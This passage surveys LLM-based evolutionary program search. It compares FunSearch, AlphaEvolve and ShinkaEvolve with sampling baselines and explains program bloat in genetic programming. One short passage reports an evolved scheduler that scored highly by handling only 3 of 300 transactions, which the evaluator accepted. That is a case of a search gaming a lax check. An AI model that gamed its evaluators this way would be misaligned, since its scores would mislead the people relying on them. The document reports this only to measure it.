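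The two communities also meet at conferences. GECCO, the main annual conference on evolutionary computation, has hosted workshops on language models. Bernardino Romera-Paredes gave a keynote in 2024 at PPSN, another long-running conference in the field. His slides, titled *FunSearch* (Romera-Paredes, 2024), explain islands, which the field had used for decades. They compare the bin-packing results with first fit and best fit, but not with the evolved rules that Burke presented at PPSN in 2006.

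In *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an academic who won a 2018 award for human-competitive results writes that, to be "injudicious", one could call AlphaEvolve "merely a GP system" that uses a language model to write and change programs. The academic adds that evolutionary algorithms have long beaten human solutions, so beating them is not a contribution in itself.

People usually credit FunSearch's success to its use of a language model as the mutation operator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that users of genetic programming (GP) have to design the possible mutations for every new problem, while a language model has already learned common patterns from human code. Much of this argument is sound, since a language model brings knowledge of the problem and usually writes complete, readable programs, which classical GP does not.

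The complaint about the design is right, but the reply about the results also seems right. On the benchmark suites, classical genetic programming never evolved ordinary programs of more than about 50 instructions, while AlphaEvolve edits files of hundreds of lines. In bin packing, Burke's first evolved rules roughly matched the first-fit heuristic. FunSearch's rules clearly beat best fit, though FunSearch probably had far more computing power.

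The language-model operator can't fully explain the results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because Lehman and Meyerson had already used it and got walking robots and small formulas. FunSearch added a million samples and a skeleton that left the model only a few lines to write, and AlphaEvolve added much stronger models. Both teams also chose problems where a computer can score partial progress, which is where genetic programming had always done best.

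## How much of the gain comes from evolution

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve combine a capable language model, thousands to millions of attempts, a well-designed evaluator and an evolutionary search, so we can't tell from their results how much the search contributes. One test is independent sampling, which gives the same model the same task many times without the search, scores every program it writes, and keeps the best one. If this does as well as evolution on the same budget, the parents, islands and archives add nothing.

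### A fixed prompt against a one-parent search

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, ran this test on four problems: the travelling salesman problem, two collections of bin-packing problems, and admissible sets, which FunSearch used to improve the cap set bound. They compared FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo with their own (1+1) search, whose prompt shows only the best program so far. Each run tested 10,000 programs. For independent sampling, the prompt always contained the same starting program.

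GPT-3.5 did worse with 100,000 independent samples than the (1+1) search did with 500 queries. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a language model needs a search around it to design good heuristics.

That comparison puts independent sampling at a disadvantage because it uses the best 0.5% or 1% of each method's programs. Independent samples all come from the same distribution, so the top 1% of 100,000 should score about the same as the top 1% of 10,000. Extra samples mainly help to find a better single program, and a user needs only one. The next table therefore shows how far the single best program from five runs of 10,000 was from the best known result, with GPT-3.5.

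| Method | Admissible sets | Bin packing, standard set | Bin packing, Weibull sizes | Travelling salesman (hundredths of a percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 9.09% | 6.57% | 0.91% | 0.56 |
| (1+1) search | 6.49% | 6.67% | 0.76% | 3.37 |
| FunSearch | 6.59% | 6.26% | 0.68% | 1.28 |
| EoH | 7.79% | 6.88% | 0.63% | 0.16 |
| ReEvo | 6.39% | 6.88% | 0.62% | 0.33 |

Sampling ranked last on two problems, in the middle on the standard bin-packing set, and ahead of both FunSearch and the (1+1) search on the travelling salesman problem. That last result depended partly on the choice of model, since sampling came last there with five of the six other models. Evolution did help, but the (1+1) search, which has no population, kept up with the larger systems on most problems, so much of the benefit probably came from showing the model a good earlier program.

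Sampling did no better with bigger models. Averaged over the four problems, the best of 10,000 samples was 4.31% from the best known result with GPT-3.5, 4.44% with GPT-4 and 4.63% with Claude 3 Opus, then the strongest model available.

### What twenty dollars buys

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. They tested each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, which favours good parent programs with few children. Robert Lange, its lead developer, helped with the runs.

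Besides independent sampling, they tested a method they call sequential conditioned sampling. The model writes 20 programs. For each program in the next round, the computer picks three programs at random from those that ran without errors and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten rounds, the process starts over with no earlier programs in the prompt.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Six of the problems are in this table:

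| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles into a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible (Heilbronn) | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Find a set of integers with many differences and few sums | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
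| Fit spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

On the sphere problem, every $20 method stopped below 440, while AlphaEvolve reached 593 with a much larger budget and more expert help. Because all three $20 methods did badly, the comparison can't show which of them would reach 593 with more money.

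Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which makes the counts of four and six out of nine shaky. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much this matters by running three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. One task was to plan how to copy data between cloud regions at low cost. EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents, did worst there in a typical run but best when each system kept the best of its 40 runs, so comparing single runs would usually have picked the wrong winner.

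The baselines also did well on ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each, where both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Their results were more mixed in ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six of them, while independent sampling did so in only two.

### Hints and formulations

The prompt can matter more than the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes and a numerical optimiser from a Python library. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. This is weak evidence, because a gap this large in favour of the hints would occur about one time in five even if they made no difference. Still, ShinkaEvolve's success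 with only about 150 programs, described in the previous section, may owe a lot to its prompt.

The same hints lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. Giving every method the same prompt is necessary for a fair comparison but may not be enough, because the prompt may suit one method better than the others.

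How people formulated the problem made the largest difference. The uncertainty inequality asks for a function that makes a certain product as small as possible. Mathematicians had built the function as a sum of four standard terms and searched for the best coefficients, which gave a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and reached 0.3521, as did all three $20 methods. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding problems, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This change improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

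They also tried the reverse, limiting the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods stopped at the same sum, 2.514.

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

An agent scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for example to draft, check and revise an answer. Gideoni and colleagues searched for scaffolds that solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. During the search, they scored each scaffold on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. They used the 2025 questions for the final test.

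Independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and an older system called ADAS all chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the new 2025 questions. These scaffolds also did worse on those questions than a simple hand-written one that asks the question several times and takes the most common answer. The hand-written scaffold's accuracy also fell, by about 5 points, presumably because the new questions were harder.

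Luck can explain most of the remaining drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to 0.5 points. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would then look about 5 points better than it is, and a search that keeps the top scorer would select it. When the researchers retested the chosen scaffolds ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the one from independent sampling.

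Retesting during the search fixed this. When only the best fifth of the scaffolds got a longer test, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers. Evolution has the same problem, and there a program that scores well by luck also becomes a parent.

### Paying by the token

Evolution uses more tokens per program than independent sampling because its prompts contain the parent and part of the archive and grow during the run, while a sampling prompt contains only the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, added up the tokens in 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, generating each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens under evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 under independent sampling. A million tokens is enough for about 43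 steps of OpenEvolve or roughly 200 samples. Any study that compares the two methods at the same number of programs gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

They then compared evolution with sampling at equal token cost. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, as a range over the three systems. A value of 1.00 means a tie.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
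|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | |
| Copying data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 | | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | | 1.15–1.25 |
| Assigning requests to servers that run language models | 1.00 | | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the other three were on the Heilbronn problem. On the last three tasks, the average advantage was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task, and the results don't show why.

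A difference of a few percent can also matter more than it seems. On circle packing, a ratio of 1.04 means that sampling stops near 2.53 when evolution reaches 2.63, and researchers in this field would consider 2.53 a failure. The limited budget also slightly favours sampling, because its scores had almost stopped rising by the end while evolution's were still going up.

AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored 5.06 times as high as the best sample, but it had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, which the evaluator accepted. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. GenProg's deletions exploited the same kind of gap in an evaluator, and taking the best of thousands of programs is a very effective way to find such gaps.

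*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer advantage for evolution, on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Over ten runs with 64 new programs each, prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 without evolution gained little after the first few programs, while three versions of evolution kept improving. The comparison held the number of programs equal, not the number of tokens, so prompting without evolution probably had a smaller token budget. But if it had already stopped improving, more samples might not have helped much.

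### What happens inside a run

Final scores can't show which steps in an evolutionary run produced a gain. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built EvoTrace to study those steps. It contains 121 runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, each 100 steps long, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. It records every program with its parents, prompt and score.

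A language model sorted the edits into nine types. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two gave exactly the same labels 74.5% of the time. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers in a program and leaves the algorithm alone. Other types were more likely to improve the score:

| Type of edit | Odds ratio for improving the score | Number of edits |
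|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Doing the same computation faster | 1.61 | 464 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 | 1,075 |

An odds ratio compares an edit type's odds of success with the odds for other edits. If other edits improved the score one time in five, the ratio of 3.58 for library changes would mean that they did so nearly one time in two. OpenEvolve's late switch to a library optimiser on circle packing fits this pattern. But library changes make up only about 1% of all edits, and they are the only type on which the model and the human failed to agree, so the most striking number in the table is also the least reliable.

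Most programs in a run are not ancestors of the final best program. The median lineage of the best program was six steps long on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, which leaves well over 90 programs outside the lineage in a run of 100 steps. Those programs may still have helped as extra examples in prompts, but counting parents does not measure this effect. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program was 15 mutations from its start, an unusually long lineage by comparison.

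Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were due to luck. For 36 moments when a run found a new best program, they sent the prompt that had produced it to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they almost never reproduced the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

The 76% is a share of the whole score, most of which the parent already had, so it doesn't support the researchers' reading that the same prompt can reproduce most of the gain. For example, if a circle packing program scores 2.60 and its parent scored 2.50, a replay at 76% would score 1.98, much worse than the parent. The replays do show that the winning program was one draw from a wide range of possible programs, and often a lucky one.

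On the contest problems, the researchers could also check whether higher scores carried over to hidden tests, because the search sees only public tests and the organisers rank programs on private ones. The private score fell about as often as it rose, and often it didn't change. The changes could be very large. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

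### The tuning gap

Changing numbers is the most common edit, and a simpler tool might be able to make those edits. Pelleriti and colleagues split a program into a structure s and a list of numbers θ, written s(θ). In a program that packs circles by trial and error, θ could include the size of each random move and the number of restarts, and s would be everything else.

They take a program from the middle of a run, freeze its structure, and search for better numbers with Bayesian optimisation. This method tests a few settings, builds a statistical model of how the score depends on them, and uses the model to choose what to test next. If f_BO is the best score it finds and f_evo is the best score of the whole evolutionary run, the tuning gap is:

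Δ = f_evo − f_BO

Suppose a program from the middle of a run scores 0.70, and evolution eventually reaches 0.90. If tuning the numbers in the earlier program raises its score to 0.86, the gap between the tuned program and evolution's final result is 0.04, so only 0.04 of the later 0.20 gain needed a change of structure. A negative gap means that the tuned program scored higher than anything evolution found afterwards.

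The researchers allowed only 24 tests per program, with a median of six numbers to tune. On a Heilbronn task, an evolutionary run finished at 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the result could also be compared with the run's final score, which tuning matched or beat 13 times. More tests could only have improved these results.

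This is a strong argument against spending the second half of a run on a language model that adjusts constants, but a weaker one against evolution as a whole, because the first half produced the structure that the researchers tuned. They also report this result only for mathematical tasks. X-evolve, described in the previous section, already divides the search in a similar way.

### Selection by itself

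Conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling in most of Gideoni and colleagues' tests, but it may itself be a kind of evolution rather than a baseline for it. In a footnote, they accept that their baselines are also a form of code evolution. In conditioned sampling, new programs build on parent programs. It lacks only selection by fitness, since a poor program that runs is as likely to become a parent as the best one.

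Some selection still remains, because programs that crash never become parents, and the prompt shows each parent's score, so the model can choose to build on the better ones. The scores probably have little effect, since Huang and colleagues found that the note with the parent's score was the least influential part of a prompt. Hiding the scores would settle this, but Gideoni and colleagues didn't try it.

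Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested selection almost on its own. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The method has no archive, no crossover and no mechanism for keeping programs diverse. In GP terms, it is a (1+1) search with 64 or 512 children per round instead of one.

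Hill Sampling was compared with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. An open model with about 20 billion parameters reached 2.635983 in under five hours, after 14 rounds of 512 programs, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's result. Hill Sampling also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, another of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues used. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, all methods tied at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score.

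Beck and colleagues then added features of larger systems to see if they helped on the Erdős problem. They tried several parents per prompt, parents chosen to be different from each other, separate subpopulations, and the output from running the program. None gave a significant advantage, and each lowered the score. However, they chose the Erdős problem because it takes the fewest rounds of improvement, so a search there has little time to get stuck and diversity has little chance to help.

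### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling did worse than evolution, while Gideoni and colleagues found that it did about as well. The results differ partly because Gideoni's programs were allowed to do more. Zhang's were short scoring functions that a fixed solver called. Gideoni's could run for five minutes and do their own numerical search, so a single sample might include an optimiser and hundreds of restarts. Most of the trial and error then happens inside the program, where it uses no tokens, and less is left for evolution to do.

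The models differ too. GPT-3.5 rarely wrote such programs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could do so on request. With plain sampling, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 on circle packing, against about 2.53 for GPT-5 mini in the token study, though budgets and prompts differed. A stronger model probably makes sampling better on any given problem, until the first few samples are already as good as the formulation allows. The gap between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that this is not a simple rule, and all of these models are far behind the best ones of late 2026.

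Stronger models also make harder problems worth trying, and a good first attempt at those problems may be impossible. Gideoni and colleagues do point to a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues on proofs of open theorems, where a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Since that system still used evolution, the result is evidence only against complicated evolution.

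Genetic programming researchers have had a similar argument, from Minsky's demand that Friedberg's machine beat chance to Jones's headless chicken test. Langdon's figures for the artificial ant show how much a fair control matters. Koza's GP looked more than 30 times better than chance when compared with one kind of random program, but slightly worse than chance when compared with random programs of the right length.

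A sampling baseline with a sixth of the tokens is an unfair control of the same kind, though sampling from a model trained on a vast amount of human code is much harder to beat than the older baseline of generating random trees. A fair test today would give evolution and sampling the same model, formulation and number of tokens, with a prompt tuned separately for each. It would also repeat every run many times and retest the winners on an evaluator that was not used in the search. None of these studies does all of that.

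## Why evolved programs grow longer than they need to be

In an evolutionary search each program builds on an earlier one, so small additions can accumulate, whereas independent samples from the same prompt stay about the same length. In the early 1990s, genetic programming researchers noticed that the average program in a run often stayed about the same size for some generations and then grew rapidly, while fitness hardly improved. They call this bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as growth in program size without a significant return in fitness.

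Runs usually start from small random programs, which may have to grow to solve the task, since a formula with three nodes can't fit a complicated curve. Bloat is growth beyond what the task requires. It slows the search, because longer programs take longer to test, and it leaves programs that are hard to read and may do worse on new data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is generally accepted.

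### Protection from crossover

The oldest explanation, which Walter Tackett credited to Andrew Singleton in 1994, is that useless code protects useful code. In x·x + 0·x, the parent from the earlier crossover examples, only one of the seven nodes (14%), the last x, is a harmless place to cut. If any branch of 21 nodes replaces that x, the tree still computes x², but 21 of its 27 nodes (78%) are now harmless places to cut.

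Both trees have the same score, but the longer one's children are much more likely to keep that score. Late in a run almost no child improves on its parent, so the programs whose children score at least as well as they do leave the most descendants.

Whether padding protects a program depends on how the operator picks its targets. Crossover makes one cut per child, which can land in the padding. But if mutation changes each node with a probability of 10%, the six nodes that matter in the example all survive with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, however much padding there is. Riccardo Poli showed that such an operator removes the advantage of useless code. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that code which makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve.

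### Removal bias

In 1998 Terence Soule and James Foster added an explanation called removal bias. Everything below an inactive node is also inactive, so inactive code is near the leaves of a tree, in small branches. Removing a small branch is more likely to be harmless than removing a big one, but the branch that crossover inserts can be any size. In x·x + 0·x, the harmless cut removes the x multiplied by 0, which is one node. The average branch of that tree has 2.4 nodes, so if the other parent has the same shape, harmless crossovers add 1.4 nodes on average.

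### More ways to be long

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular search operator. Once a search has stopped improving, it drifts among programs with equal scores. More of these are long than short, so a search with no bias among them will mostly find long ones. With only x, 0 and +, for example, the function x can be written in one way with a single node (x itself), two ways with three nodes (x + 0 and 0 + x), 6 ways with five, 20 with seven and 70 with nine.

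Langdon and Poli compared runs on the artificial ant problem with and without selection for fitness, and concluded that selection causes programs to grow. Tackett had earlier found that programs grew in proportion to how strongly selection favoured fitter programs, and that there was no bloat when selection ignored fitness.

These results suggest that the greater number of long programs isn't the whole explanation for growth. Long programs outnumber short ones with or without selection, yet crossover without selection did not make programs grow.

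In 2002 Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested protection, removal bias and drift against each other. When they added single-node mutations to the search, programs grew more, as one would expect if useless code is there for protection. Children tended to do worse when crossover removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch mattered much less, which fits removal bias. They concluded that their results supported protection and removal bias and counted against drift.

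### Crossover bias

In 2007 Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed an explanation that doesn't involve useless code. If two seven-node trees cross over and the operator swaps the whole of one tree for a single leaf of the other, the children have one node and 13 nodes. The average is still seven, but the sizes are now very unequal. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, including many with only one node.

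Tiny programs can't solve any task of practical interest, so selection removes them and the average program size rises. Crossover then makes more tiny programs, selection removes those too, and the average rises again.

### How fast programs grow

Most of these explanations do not predict a rate of growth. The protection argument led some researchers to expect exponential growth, which was wrong for trees. Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* derived a rate from the drift argument. If the search wanders among programs of equal score, its trees should come to look like typical random trees. A typical random binary tree with n functions is about 2√(πn) levels deep, so size grows with the square of depth. A tree with 100 levels has about 1,600 nodes, and one with 200 levels about 6,400.

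In earlier experiments, the depth of program trees had grown by about one level per generation. At that rate, doubling the number of generations should quadruple a program's size, at least once programs have more than about a thousand nodes. Smaller programs should grow more slowly, with size proportional to the number of generations raised to the power of about 1.3. Langdon had measured powers between 1.2 and 1.5 over the first 50 generations, so doubling the generations multiplied the size by 2.3 to 2.8.

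To see whether growth would reach the quadratic limit, he ran two toy problems for up to 600 generations. The first was to fit the formula x⁴ − x², which can be written with eleven nodes. One of the ten runs got stuck on a three-node program and never bloated. In the others, the power started at about 1.0 on average and rose to 1.9 by generation 400. Three runs stopped early because a program had reached a million nodes.

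The second problem was the 6-multiplexer, in which two of six input bits pick one of the other four as the answer. The power had reached only 1.5 after 600 generations on this problem. Langdon attributes this to the programs becoming so large that crossover rarely damaged them. In some generations every program had the same score, so selection had no differences to act on and the pressure to grow weakened.

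### Runs of a hundred thousand generations

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) returned to the multiplexer with far longer runs. In a typical run with 500 programs, generation 312 was the first in which every program had a perfect score. The trees kept growing after that, into the hundreds of thousands of nodes, but the average tree also shrank for long stretches.

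Hardly any of this code affected the output. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. A tree from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 did. These instructions were around the root, separated from the rest of the tree by branches that always return the same value. For example, a branch that ANDs a bit with its opposite always returns 0. If another AND joins that branch to other code, the result is 0 whatever the other code does, so crossover can change that code without affecting the output. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover changed only code cancelled in this way in 99.6% of children.

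The runs also provide a check on removal bias. Langdon looked at 6,695 children that were less fit than their parents, both of which had a perfect score. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root and 30% were larger, so damaging crossovers tended to remove more than they added. But 90% of those parents were smaller than the average program, and this size gap was much wider than the one between child and parent. Small programs were at a disadvantage in these runs mainly because crossover was more likely to hit their useful part.

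From this, Langdon estimated where bloat should stop. Each generation has as many crossovers as the population has programs, and the chance that one of them hits the useful core is roughly the core's share of the tree. When

tree size ≈ population size × core size,

about one crossover per generation does damage. In one of the runs with 500 programs the core averaged 497 nodes, which puts the limit near 250,000. In larger trees there is often no damaged child for selection to remove, so the average size wanders up and down at random. If it wanders far enough down, crossover starts to do damage again, small programs lose out, and growth resumes.

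He tested this with ten runs of 100,000 generations, with only 50 programs each and no cap on program size, and expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average tree was at most 6% of that size. The typical average size across runs was 42,507 nodes, within a factor of two of the estimate. The agreement is only rough, because eight of the ten runs never solved the problem and the size of the core in these runs is unknown.

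### Selection and size in one equation

Subtree crossover that treats both parents alike removes as much code as it adds, on average. Poli and colleagues point out that the expected average size of the next generation therefore equals the average size of the selected parents. Any explanation of bloat under this kind of crossover must then involve longer programs being more likely to be selected.

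With fitness-proportionate selection, this gives a short formula. Let s be a program's size and f its fitness, with higher being better, and let s̄ and f̄ be their averages over a population of N programs. A program's chance of selection is f/(N·f̄). The expected size of a parent is therefore the average of s·f, divided by f̄. Subtracting the current average size s̄ leaves:

expected change in average size = (average of s·f − s̄·f̄) / f̄ = Cov(s, f) / f̄

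Cov(s, f) is the covariance of size and fitness, which is positive if longer programs tend to be fitter. Here is a population of four:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness − 0.16 × size | New chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 19.2% | 4.2 | 23.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 26.9% | 5.4 | 30.0% |
| 15 | 6 | 23.1% | 3.6 | 20.0% |
| 20 | 8 | 30.8% | 4.8 | 26.7% |

The average size is 12.5 and the average fitness is 6.5. The covariance of size and fitness is 5, so the expected change in average size is 5/6.5, or about 0.77, and the average rises to about 13.3 in one generation. Stronger selection increases the effect. With tournaments of two, the same four programs would give an expected average size of 15.

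The last two columns show parsimony pressure, the most common remedy for bloat. It subtracts c times the size from each program's fitness before selection. The covariance of size with the adjusted fitness is Cov(s, f) − c·Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes, so growth stops when:

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

In the example this is 5/31.25 = 0.16, and the expected average size stays at 12.5. However, the best program is no longer the most likely parent.

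Most GP systems keep c constant, which gives only partial control over average size, according to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012). The covariance changes during a run, so the right c changes too. In *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy* (2013), Poli and McPhee worked out how to reset c accordingly, so that they could hold the average size close to a target or make programs grow in some phases and shrink in others. The optimisation software HeuristicLab includes a slightly more general version, c = Cov(s, f)/Cov(s, sᵏ), which is the same formula when k is 1.

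### When the operator adds the length

The equation assumes that variation leaves the average size alone, and a language model gives no such guarantee. Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, has a second term for changes between parent and child:

expected change in average size = Cov(s, f) / f̄ + (average of f·d) / f̄

Here d is how much longer, on average, a program's children are than the program itself. Suppose a language model makes every program 10% longer, perhaps by adding a special case or a comment. In the example, selection still adds 0.77 to the average size and the model now adds 1.33, so the average rises from 12.5 to 14.6.

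Parsimony pressure can cancel this as well, but c has to rise from 0.16 to about 0.27. At that setting, the shortest program, which has the lowest fitness, has a 29% chance of selection, while the best program has 21%. If the operator keeps adding code, controlling size through selection alone can favor worse programs.

The classical explanations may not carry over well to language models. Removal bias and crossover bias depend on swapping random branches, which a language model doesn't do. Useless code probably also gives less protection, since a model that reads the whole program doesn't choose its edits at random. The drift argument applies to any unbiased search, but a language model is heavily biased towards code that looks like its training data. A bias towards adding code would matter more than any of these, and it would make programs grow even without selection. One could test for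 it with a version of Tackett's experiment, in which the model rewrites randomly chosen parents for many generations.

### Growth with language models

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured more than 20 features of the code that LLaMEA and EoH produced on three tasks: designing general-purpose optimisation algorithms, bin packing, and guiding a search for short routes in the travelling salesman problem. Programs tended to get longer, in tokens, as they evolved. The trend was clearest in LLaMEA, especially with GPT-4o.

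More complex programs tended to score better on the first two tasks, but simpler ones tended to score better on the travelling salesman problem. These patterns also depended on the model. On the first task, for instance, programs with deeper nesting scored better with GPT-4 Turbo but worse with GPT-4o.

The positive correlations are weak evidence that the extra code helped. Programs late in a search are usually better than early ones, and here they were also longer, so length and quality would correlate even if the added code did nothing.

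The travelling salesman results look more like bloat. The version of LLaMEA with built-in parameter tuning found a near-optimal heuristic within its first 20 programs and then stopped improving. Van Stein and colleagues report that complexity on this task clearly increased as more programs were tested. If simpler programs score better and programs still get longer, the growth must come from the model's own edits, not from selection. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation between simplicity and score is for the average complexity of a function, while the growth is in the length of the whole program.

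Pelleriti and colleagues compared the best program of each EvoTrace run with its starting program. On the mathematical tasks, the typical best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. On the programming-contest problems, where the runs started from much larger programs, the length hardly changed.

Growth of a third over 100 steps is tiny compared with the growth of Langdon's trees, but a typical lineage on the mathematical tasks has only six steps, so its programs grow by about 5% per step. At that rate, programs would be about 11 times as long after 50 steps in a lineage. This extrapolation from two medians is crude, but the modest ratio doesn't rule out a problem in longer searches.

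The growth in EvoTrace is mostly not bloat in the strict sense, because a run's best program changes only when the score improves, so each increase in length came with some gain. Useless lines could still have been added along with useful ones, and a line count doesn't distinguish them. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five steps earlier, so a search can write a lot of code without its programs getting longer.

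The clearest case of bloat comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*. They used a language model to evolve selection rules for GP. Each candidate is a Python function that chooses parents, and its score is how well a GP system using it fits formulas to four data sets. The search ran for 20 generations of 20 candidates. They ran it with and without measures against bloat, and also with and without expert advice in the prompt on what makes a good selection rule:

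| Model | Expert advice | Lines with bloat control | Lines without | Score with bloat control | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The programs became two to six times as long and scored no better. Each figure is the median of three runs, except the 222-line result, for which only one run finished within 24 hours. Zhang and colleagues also argue that bloat can make a search stagnate. The final scores in the table give little support for this, though the paper reports faster progress with bloat control. The extra length does cost money, since the user pays for every token.

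### Keeping programs short

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on program size or depth, though GP systems often reach it early. In one of Langdon's test problems, program depth started at about 3.6 levels and grew by 1.2 per generation, so the population hit the usual limit of 17 levels after about a dozen generations.

When a child exceeds the size limit, many GP systems return a copy of the parent instead. This favors programs close to the limit, since their children exceed it most often, and the population fills up with programs of nearly the maximum size. Poli and colleagues recommend giving the oversized child a fitness of zero or trying the operation again. They also suggest guessing the size of the smallest solution and setting the limit 50% to 200% above it. With a language model, each new attempt requires another call.

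Poli's Tarpeian method acts on selection instead. It picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and gives them a fitness of zero without running them. This saves testing time, which would be useful for a system like AlphaEvolve, where one test can take hours. But it also discards some good programs.

FunSearch uses length only to choose between programs in the same cluster, which all have the same scores. In the released code, it subtracts the shortest length in the cluster from each program's length, divides by the longest length, and picks the program with probability proportional to e to the power of minus the result. For programs of 100, 200 and 400 characters, the chances of being picked are about 44%, 35% and 21%. The shortest program is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest, and being short gives a program no advantage over a better one in a different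 cluster.

A strict version of this rule, which always prefers the shorter of two equally good programs, can stop a search from making progress. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses an artificial problem in which a program's score improves only after it gains several copies of the same symbol. The first few copies make the program longer without raising its score, so the strict rule rejects them and the search never reaches the improvement. FunSearch's mild preference for shorter programs still gives longer ones a fair chance of becoming parents, so it should do less harm in such cases.

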